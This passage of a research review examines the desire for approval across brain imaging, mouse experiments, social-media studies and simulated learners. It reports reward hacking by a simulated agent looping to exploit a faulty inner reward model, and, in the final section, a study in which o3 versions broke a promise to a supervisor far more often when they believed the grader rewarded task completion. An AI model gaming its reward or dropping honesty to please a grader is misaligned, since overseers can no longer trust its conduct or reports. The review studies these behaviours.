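*The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity* suggests that agreeing with a few experts may feel better than agreeing with many lay people because it has more often led to rewards. An inborn tendency to pay attention to skilled people would predict the same preference, so the preference may not be learned from rewards.

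Activity in the striatum also doesn't show whether people value praise for its own sake or as a means to something else. A participant might enjoy a flattering description because it suggests that people will be friendly, or because it confirms what they already believed about themselves. *Being right, but losing money* gives the example of a passenger whose driver ignores their directions and takes a slower route. The passenger may feel satisfied at having been right, even though they will arrive late and nobody has praised them.

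Researchers could test some of these explanations by telling participants that a computer had chosen the descriptions at random. If the striatum no longer responded to a flattering word, participants had probably wanted the information or goodwill it seemed to convey. If it still responded, the cause might be an old association or a liking for the word itself. Researchers could learn more about where the desire for approval comes from by comparing brain scans of people who had received very different amounts of praise in childhood, though genes could also contribute to any difference.

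### Mice that need company

Animal experiments can identify the cells involved and test what they do. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice for up to five days from the sisters they lived with. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together when reunited. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. The mice's response to isolation resembles hunger more closely than children's does, because the effect on children did not grow steadily with time spent alone.

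The researchers found two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region that also controls hunger and thirst. The isolation cells were active while a mouse was alone and inactive when it had company, and the reunion cells did the reverse. When the researchers switched on the isolation cells with light, mice that already had company sought more contact. The mice also avoided places where this had happened, which suggests that the activity was unpleasant. Switching on the reunion cells made isolated mice seek less contact, and the mice preferred places where this had happened.

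Most of the reunion cells inhibit other neurons, and some connect directly to the isolation cells. Byrnes proposed a similar arrangement for the "friend" and "enemy" cells in his theory of approval, so the finding makes his circuit somewhat more plausible but doesn't show that it exists. Reunion also triggered the release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to money and praise in people.

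The mice were satisfied mostly by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still behaved as if they had been alone. Isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare tunnel. The soft touch reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation cells the researchers recorded.

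A cloth tunnel can't approve of a mouse, so these cells respond to something much simpler than approval. Company and approval also don't always occur together. Someone may share an office with colleagues who despise them, and a novelist may get admiring letters from readers she will never meet. An inborn need for company could still lead a child to want approval, because people spend more time with those they like. But the child would first have to learn this, or inherit another mechanism that responds to what other people think. Liu and colleagues' experiment therefore supports an inborn need for closeness more strongly than an inborn wish for approval.

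Inherited differences affected even how much contact mice sought after isolation, which varied widely across six strains. Cells in the more sensitive of two strains also responded more strongly to being alone. Touch may also matter less in some strains, since isolated mice from the less sensitive strain did not prefer the cloth tunnel.

### Likes and the time between posts

On social media, approval often takes the form of a "like", which another user gives by pressing a button. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people to see whether likes affect how soon they post again. They adapted a model of how quickly rats press a lever for food. In a simple form, the net benefit of posting after a wait of τ days is:

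R − C/τ − rτ

R is the number of likes the post receives. C/τ is the effort of posting, which is greater when people post in quick succession. The last term is the number of likes forgone by waiting, where r is the average rate at which the person has been receiving likes. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, so the best wait is τ = √(C/r). If C is 16 and someone receives four likes a day, they should post every two days. If the rate rises to 16 likes a day, they should post every day, because they now forgo more likes for each day they wait.

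Users did post sooner when the model estimated that their recent reward rate had been high:

| Site | Users | Wait when the reward rate was high rather than low | Change in wait for each 1% rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2,039 | 18% shorter | −0.34% |
| Men's fashion forum | 541 | 8% shorter | −0.18% |
| Women's fashion forum | 773 | 16% shorter | −0.41% |
| Gardening forum | 813 | 18% shorter | −0.38% |

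The simple formula implies a fall of about 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise. People responded in that direction, but less strongly. On Instagram, the difference between high and low rates was about eight hours. The full model described about 70 per cent of Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. But users fell into four groups with different patterns of learning, and one group barely responded to likes.

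Likes and posting could be linked for reasons other than reward. Someone on holiday may take better photographs, which attract more likes, and also have more to post. On Instagram, people can earn money from a large audience, although this is less likely on a gardening forum. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous images whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers controlled how many likes each post appeared to receive, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

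The researchers set the number of likes themselves, so holidays and better photographs can't explain this result. Likes from strangers in a short experiment also bring hardly any practical benefit, which counts against the theory that people seek approval only to gain a useful reputation. But participants may have taken likes as evidence that their jokes were funny, or brought habits from real platforms, where popularity does bring benefits. Researchers could run something like a devaluation test by telling participants that automated accounts gave all the likes, then checking whether more likes still made them post sooner.

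Habit also appears to matter outside the laboratory. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. They compared seven models, including some in which people kept posting at their usual pace regardless of the response. The models that combined habit with learning from likes described users best and outperformed the 2021 model. Frequent posters relied more on habit.

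People still tended to post again sooner after a post got more likes than usual, and the models without reward learning could not reproduce this pattern. The typical user received only about one like per post, so the result doesn't apply only to people with a large audience. But neither the pattern nor the model rules out other influences. Turner and colleagues assumed, for example, that waiting longer does not change how many likes a post gets, although platforms may show posts by frequent users to more people.

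### Likes and moral outrage

What people post is closer to a value than how often they post, because they could post more often to get likes without changing anything they care about. William Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual, they tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small. A doubling of likes and shares predicted an increase of roughly 2 to 3 per cent.

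A worsening scandal could make people angrier on both days and their followers more eager to share angry tweets. To separate the effect of feedback from that of events, Brady and colleagues varied the feedback on simulated platforms in two experiments with 240 people. Participants expressed more outrage when it brought them more approval.

They also adjusted to how much outrage other people expressed. On Twitter, likes and shares had less effect in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. One explanation is that people there could see what their network approved of from other users' posts, so they had less to learn from the response to their own. This fits the theory that approval works partly as information about what others want.

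People who express more outrage may not feel more of it. They could use angrier words purely to win likes and go back to milder ones with a different audience. Allport would have expected some people to come to feel the outrage they expressed, but the study did not follow its users into a setting where outrage brought no approval. The link between findings about online outrage and reward processing in the brain is also uncertain. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, describes the mechanism that would connect them as hypothetical.

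### Does approval matter more in adolescence?

Many psychologists think teenagers are unusually sensitive to approval. da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues tested this in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), using 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 people estimated to be 13 to 19 years old and 8,895 estimated to be 30 to 39. They fitted the model that Lindström and colleagues had used and compared the two groups' learning rates. The adolescents' average rate was 44 per cent higher, but individuals varied so much that a random adolescent would have a higher rate than a random adult only about 52 per cent of the time.

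The true difference in learning rates may be larger. In the researchers' test on artificial data, estimated learning rates correlated at only 0.18 with the true ones, and such errors make groups look more alike. A higher learning rate is also hard to interpret. Teenagers may adjust their behaviour faster after any reward, or each like may be worth more to them. They may also get likes from different people, since their followers are more likely to include most of the people they see every day.

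An experiment by da Silva Pinho and colleagues removed that last difference. In it, 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 used a simulated platform for 14 minutes. Posts received 28 to 34 likes in the first half and 6 to 18 in the second. After the drop, the younger group's mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the older group's fell by about 3. But the drop did not change the younger group's posting speed any more than the older group's, so the experiment did not reproduce the difference in learning seen in the Instagram data. Everyone also got more likes in the first half, so the younger group's mood may have fallen further because they got bored or tired sooner.

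Turner and colleagues also found that younger Twitter users relied more on likes and less on habit, but age accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of the differences between people in how much they relied on habit. *An effort-based social feedback paradigm reveals aversion to popularity* measured how much effort people would make for social feedback. It reports that adolescents were more motivated and that socially anxious participants were averse to popularity, so wider approval does not appeal equally to everyone.

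Other studies do not find a simple rise. In 2014 Jones and colleagues tested 120 people aged 8 to 25 on their task with the three peers. Adolescents learned less than children and adults did from differences in how often each peer approved, and they responded to positive feedback much the same whichever peer gave it. This could mean that any approval motivates adolescents, but a higher learning rate would not produce this pattern.

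In *Social seeking declines in young adolescents*, Dubey, Ropar and Hamilton (2017) let 255 people aged 4 to 20 choose between short films of smiling adults and films of rotating household objects. Participants had to open up to three locks on the screen to see a film, which let the researchers measure how much effort they would make. Young children, older adolescents and young adults preferred the smiling faces, but those aged about 9 to 12 did not. Young adolescents may have lost interest in adults rather than in people generally, and the study measured interest in watching smiles, not in earning them. Dubey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which children aged 8 to 12 improved more on a task when they could win money than when they could see friendly faces.

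These results make it doubtful that adolescence increases the value of every social reward. Puberty may instead make the opinions of peers in particular matter more. Dahl and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents believed that peers were occasionally judging them. Connections within a brain network that detects important events differed with the adolescents' stage of puberty. But this network responds to being left out as well as to being included, so teenagers may be noticing other people's judgements more without enjoying approval more.

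Comparing children of different ages can't separate the effects of puberty from those of starting at a new school or getting a first phone. Researchers could compare classmates of the same age who are at different stages of puberty, and measure how hard they work for approval from a friend, a stranger and a teacher. Even then, people may treat a physically mature 12-year-old differently, so that child would have different experiences to learn from.

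## Simulated learners and how well they match people

A programmer can give two simulated learners exactly the same history of approval, which researchers can't do with two 12-year-olds. The programmer decides what a learner finds rewarding at the start, controls all the approval it receives, and can stop that approval at any time. Simulations are therefore a good way to find out what a theory implies, though not whether it is true of children.

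### A caregiver who leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, used a simulation to study how a learner can keep values after the approval that reinforced them stops. The simulated learner, or agent, is a red arrow on a five-by-five grid, with one green square and three obstacles placed at random. In each round the agent has 20 steps, and at each step it can turn or move forward. Moving forward carries a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the green square. Without the caregiver, reaching the square earns no reward.

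While the caregiver was there, a plain reinforcement learner got steadily better at reaching the green square. When the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, the learner's performance soon fell to zero. This is because a trip of four moves to the green square is worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver there and −0.18 without, so the learner does better by staying where it is once the caregiver has gone.

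Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added an internalised social reward model, which learns to predict the caregiver's rewards. The agent's total reward for an action is now:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

- U is the utility, or total reward, that the agent tries to maximise over time.
- R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is only the cost of moving.
- R_s is the social reward from the caregiver.
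- R_i is the internal reward, which is the agent's prediction of what the caregiver would have given.
- P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent.

The last term is zero while the caregiver is present, so the agent works for real approval. After the caregiver leaves, the middle term is zero and the agent works for predicted approval instead. If it predicts approval of 0.4 for reaching the green square, a four-move trip there is still worth 0.22. In the simulation, this agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

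The agent trains its inner model only on rewards it received while the caregiver was present, so the internal reward doesn't fade when the caregiver is away. Under the prediction-error rule, each "well done" without a treat lowers the learned value of praise, but in this model the agent learns nothing from the caregiver's absence. That is a reasonable assumption about children too, since a boy learns nothing new about what would please his mother from her being at work.

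Under the same assumption, a child whose parent stays but stops reacting gets neither real nor predicted approval, because P is still 1 and R_s is 0. Most parents gradually stop praising a child for tidying up, and the formula implies that the child should then stop tidying, at least while the parents are watching. Real children may instead take the silence to mean that their parents now expect tidiness. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested only a sudden departure, though they note that their framework also allows a gradual one.

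### New grids and a blocked path

A child has to apply what they learned at home to situations their parents never saw. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner thought an inner model might help, because predicting the reward for one action is easier than knowing a whole sequence of good moves. They trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. One group could not learn further. A second practised for another 6,000 rounds using only its internal rewards, and a third practised with the caregiver's real rewards.

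The agents that used internal rewards did significantly better than those that had stopped learning. They did not differ significantly from those with a real caregiver, although ten runs of each version may have been too few to detect a modest difference. But the extra obstacles changed only the route, and the caregiver still wanted the agent to reach a green square. Finding a new route to a familiar goal is easier than what Nell did when she told the shopkeeper about the extra change, because she had to see that keeping quiet would be a kind of dishonesty.

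In another task, the caregiver rewarded the red agent when a second arrow reached the green square. A boulder blocked that arrow's path, and only the red agent could move it. After the caregiver left, the plain learner stopped helping, while the agent with an inner model kept clearing the path on grids it had never seen. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they are generous.

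The comparison overstates how closely the agent matches people. To do the task, the agent only has to predict a reward when a certain arrow is on a certain square, and it doesn't need to understand that the other arrow wants anything. The children in Hao and Du's experiment sorted the most cards when they heard that a sick child was very miserable, so the sick child's feelings mattered to them in a way that this program doesn't represent.

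### When the inner model is wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained the inner model on only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached fewer green squares. It had learned to move in loops that got high scores from its faulty inner model. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a clear case of a learned proxy goal.

Such a loop can yield a net reward even after the penalty for moving. Suppose the inner model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.2 for entering one ordinary square. Stepping off that square and back on incurs a penalty of 2 × 0.045 = 0.09, so each loop brings 0.11. Three loops are worth more than a trip to a green square four moves away. Teachers can create loops by accident, as people did when they trained cartoon dogs, but here the caregiver's rewards were fine and the agent had learned the wrong thing from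 them.

In the full simulations, each doubling of the number of rewards cut the inner model's squared error about tenfold. If that rate held throughout, an agent with a twelfth of the data would have an error nearly 4,000 times as large. Nobody knows whether children's understanding of their parents improves nearly as fast. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner nevertheless suggest that this kind of reasoning could explain when a child is ready for independence. More time with a caregiver makes the child's inner model more accurate, but it takes effort from the caregiver and delays the child's working life. The child should leave when the drawbacks of one more piece of feedback would outweigh its benefit.

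A child who misreads a few early scoldings could end up like the looping agent. A boy whose parents hushed him whenever the baby was asleep might conclude that good children are silent, and say nothing through lunch with a grandmother who wants to talk. But his parents will probably notice and explain, whereas the simulated caregiver never returns. Children also learn from several people, so one misunderstanding is less likely to last.

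The model can't explain why people want approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the learner is socially motivated, so R_s is in the formula from the start. Without that term, an agent could learn to predict the caregiver's smiles perfectly and still not care about them. The simulation would give the same results whether the social reward stands for an inborn desire or one that a child has already learned through food and comfort.

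### How evolution could select a taste for approval

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, address the step that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner leave out. They separate an agent's rewards from its fitness, which is how successful its life is in evolutionary terms. The agent learns from its rewards and never sees its fitness. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function as the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments in which the agent might live:

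r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent's life while it learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over possible environments. In the simulations, r* differed from the obvious candidate, a function that rewards exactly what increases fitness.

In one simulation, an agent lived in four connected rooms with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. Agents with this small penalty for thirst achieved much higher fitness than agents whose rewards depended only on hunger. But if the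 penalty was too large, agents drank so much that they had too little time to eat.

Approval could play the same role for people that water played for these agents. A child whom nobody likes may go hungry, so an inborn taste for approval could have evolved even if approval was useful only as a means to getting things like food. The agents' best reward function also had to be finely balanced, which fits the common observation that people who care too much about approval neglect other things.

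The simulation also suggests what evolution might provide and what each individual might have to learn. Agents needed water in every environment, so a dislike of thirst was always useful and could be part of the reward function. The location of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it. Similarly, children might be born wanting other people's goodwill but have to learn whether their community gives it for boldness or for modesty.

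A different simulation showed why it can be useful to want something before it brings any benefit. Agents could open two boxes, but food appeared in them only in the second half of the agents' lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes more than leaving them shut. Agents with this function played with the boxes for 10,000 steps, so they had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for food had to start learning then. Similarly, a three-year-old who enjoys pleasing people may be practising for a time when she will need allies.

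These results are some evidence against the idea that a learned wish for approval would have served children as well as an innate one. An agent whose rewards depended only on food could in principle learn to drink, but it learned too slowly. However, the agents used a simple learning method that relied on cached values. Singh and colleagues stress that the best reward function depends on the learner as well as the environment, and a learner that could plan or learn from others might need less help from evolution.

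Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list and picked the best one, rather than simulating evolution. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) does simulate evolution, with a population of agents that are born and die. In that simulation, rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food, and evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. If the same holds for approval, a stable inborn taste for it would have been likely to evolve only if approval made a real difference to survival. This is still an argument by analogy from food and water, because none of these simulated agents had companions to approve of them.

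### Players who care about their reputation

Researchers can also put simulated learners in groups and compare them directly with groups of people. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a video game called Clean Up. Five players collect apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and eventually stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but nobody can clean and pick apples at the same time. Each player therefore does best by leaving the cleaning to others, but if everyone does so, there are soon no apples.

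The researchers had 120 people, mostly in their early twenties, play in groups of five for money. In seven of each group's games, every player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In another seven, all the other players looked the same and people could see only their own record. When people could identify one another, they cleaned more and their groups earned more.

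Most simulated learners never learn to cooperate in Clean Up, because cleaning earns them nothing directly. Hughes and colleagues gave theirs an extra, internal reward for reputation:

r_i = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The first part applies only when the agent has cleaned less than average, and the second only when it has cleaned more. The researchers set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent that has cleaned two units less than average loses 5.4, while one that has cleaned two units more loses 0.36. The first loss represents a bad reputation, and the second the annoyance of doing other people's work.

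Like the human groups, the simulated groups cleaned more and earned more when they had accurate information about who had cleaned than when the researchers added noise to it. Both kinds of group took turns cleaning rather than dividing the river into territories. The results match only in the direction of these effects, because the researchers used different settings for apple growth and pollution in the two versions of the game.

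Turn-taking is weaker evidence for a reputation motive than it seems, because almost any learner with a reason to clean might have taken turns. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to discover than keeping to separate territories. A player who sees a cleaner come back to the orchard can learn that the river will soon need attention, but five players moving at random are very unlikely to end up in five separate territories.

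The effect of anonymity is more informative. Hughes and colleagues point out that several earlier models produced cooperation by making agents dislike unequal earnings or copy how helpful others were. These models don't depend on knowing who did what, so they give no reason to expect anonymity to matter. But reputation may not be why people cleaned more when they were identifiable. Players could give up four points to take 40 from someone else, and this threat works better when they can tell who has been idle. The researchers don't claim that reputation must be the explanation.

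The formula also fits a fear of disgrace better than a desire for admiration. An agent gets its best internal reward, which is zero, by doing exactly as much as the average. This gives it no incentive to be the most generous player, although Hughes and colleagues based their model on the theory that people compete to appear generous. As in the caregiver simulation, the researchers also built in the motive, along with the knowledge that cleaning improves reputation, so the model can't explain how people come to care about reputation.

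### Five things people do

The table compares a simple reward learner with models that extend it. The simple learner has a fixed reward function and treats praise like any other reward.

| What people do | Simple reward learner | Extended model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a value after the rewards stop | No | Yes, by predicting the missing rewards |
| Work out the intention behind praise | No | Yes, by inferring what the teacher wants |
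| Lose interest in an activity after a reward | No | Partly |
| Judge their own values | No | No |
| Give some people's approval more weight | Partly | Mostly, if experience shows who is reliable |

The inner model of a caregiver explains why values persist, but not why some children's values last longer than others'. Like the simple model, it can't distinguish the willing toddlers in Kochanska's study from the grudging ones if both pleased their mothers equally. A modeller could add a term for whether the child accepted the rule, but most of the problem is explaining why some children accept it and others don't.

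Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their agent can't read intentions. In the boulder task, a caregiver would naturally praise the agent as soon as it had moved the boulder, since its part was then over. The agent would learn that moving boulders is good in itself, and might go on moving boulders that were in nobody's way. Ho and colleagues' learners, which were programmed to work out what a teacher wanted, should avoid this mistake. But those learners already had a motive to do what the teacher wanted, so a full account would have to combine their ability to infer what a teacher wants with the persistent inner reward of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent.

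Using feedback from real parents would also help. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) describes simulated learners whose reward models came from recorded conversations between children and caregivers. It trains a separate reward model on each of four kinds of response, including emotional ones. This is a clear improvement on an invented reward of 0.4. But the study is about grammar, and each reward model still turns a child's remark into a single number. A parent's "are you sure?" might be a question, a warning or a joke, and a learner given only a number can't know which.

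Rewards that weaken interest are harder to model. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller, 2013) simulates a learner with a planning system and a habit system. The planning system gets an internal reward whenever its picture of the world improves, which makes exploring rewarding, but the habit system does not. The learner plans only when the likely benefit of better information exceeds R̄ × τ, the reward it forgoes by planning, where R̄ is its recent average reward and τ is the time planning takes. Suppose the likely benefit is 0.3 and planning takes 0.1 units of time. When the average reward is 2, the learner forgoes 0.2 by planning, so it plans. When the average reward is 5, it would forgo 0.5, so it falls back on habit.

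Large prizes therefore make the learner less curious. After the prizes stopped, the simulated learner was less active than one that had never received any, as in the undermining experiments. It also did worse at complex tasks when the researchers promised it larger rewards. The model is less convincing for the children who drew with felt-tip pens, because they had only a few minutes to form a habit. It also can't explain why promised certificates reduced the children's interest but surprise ones didn't.

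*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Benabou and Tirole, 2003) can explain that difference, because only a promised reward reveals to a child what the adult expects. An offer can suggest that a task is dull, and it can also make a child doubt their ability. A girl might reason that her teacher would not offer a prize for reading unless he thought she would find it hard. The offer then motivates her only weakly at first and discourages her in the long run. This account assumes that the child thinks about the teacher's reasons, so it belongs with the models in which learners infer intentions.

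A good model should also predict when rewards don't reduce later interest. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which rewards had no average effect on later interest. Perhaps these people made fewer inferences about why someone was rewarding them, or perhaps the tasks were less interesting to begin with. Self-determination theory would explain the result in terms of competence and autonomy, and researchers have begun to model competence mathematically. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) discusses agents that get a reward for the changes they cause in their surroundings, with the reward shrinking as a situation becomes familiar. This reward could represent the enjoyment of being effective, but it does not represent the feeling of being controlled, which Ryan and Deci's explanation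 depends on.

None of these models can evaluate its own values. Suppose the agent on the grid could remove its reward for green squares. It would have to assess this change using its present reward function, which assigns 0.22 to each trip of four moves, so the change would count as a pure loss, however the agent had acquired that reward. People can reject a value even when it has served them well. For example, a woman who realises that she learned her contempt for a neighbouring village from a bullying uncle may disown it, even if it has never harmed her.

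A model can imitate some of this by setting one reward against another, much as shard theory does. But that doesn't capture the woman's case, because she rejects her contempt on the basis of where it came from. Some work on self-reflection in machines has a different aim. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that rewards an agent for acting as it would if it learned half as fast. An agent could do this well by knowing how it learns, without judging whether its goals are worth having.

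A simple learner can discover that some people approve more often than others, as adults did in Jones's experiment with three peers, but it can't work out whose approval is deserved. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an agent that receives constant feedback from several evaluators, some of them unreliable, and only occasional evidence of what is actually good. The agent uses this evidence to check which evaluators to trust, rather than to learn directly what to do.

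A violin student could do something similar. Suppose four friends praise her bad performances as readily as her good ones, and her teacher judges nine performances in ten correctly. Her friends' praise should not change her opinion of how she played. But if her teacher criticises a performance that she had thought equally likely to be good or bad, the odds are 9 to 1 that it was bad. She can learn how reliable each person's judgment is from a few auditions, and then believe her teacher even when all four friends disagree.

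This method works for the violin because an audition is a fairly independent test. It is less clear what could serve as a test for values such as modesty or tradition, where other people's approval may be most of the evidence a child ever gets. People also give weight to approval for reasons other than accuracy. Byrnes's son cared more about his parents' admiration than about a four-year-old's, but he probably hadn't compared how accurate their past judgments were. Byrnes's own formula fits this behavior better.

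### The comparison with AI

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their learner with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which companies often train on human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns from those predictions, much as the agent learns from its inner model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system can also learn to do what it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to convince some copies that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and convinced others of the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding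 task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if they believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. A pupil who is honest only when honesty earns marks behaves in much the same way, and Højmark and colleagues note that their measure, like most tests of children, can't show whether approval is sought for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the analogy with children is limited. The grader in this experiment was a program, and it had no relationship with the model that could make its approval matter as a parent's does. After training on human feedback, the company usually keeps the reward model rather than releasing it with the language model, whereas a child who has internalised a parent's standard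 still has it after leaving home. Children also start life with needs of their own, including closeness, and they can ask their parents why a rule matters and reject the answer.
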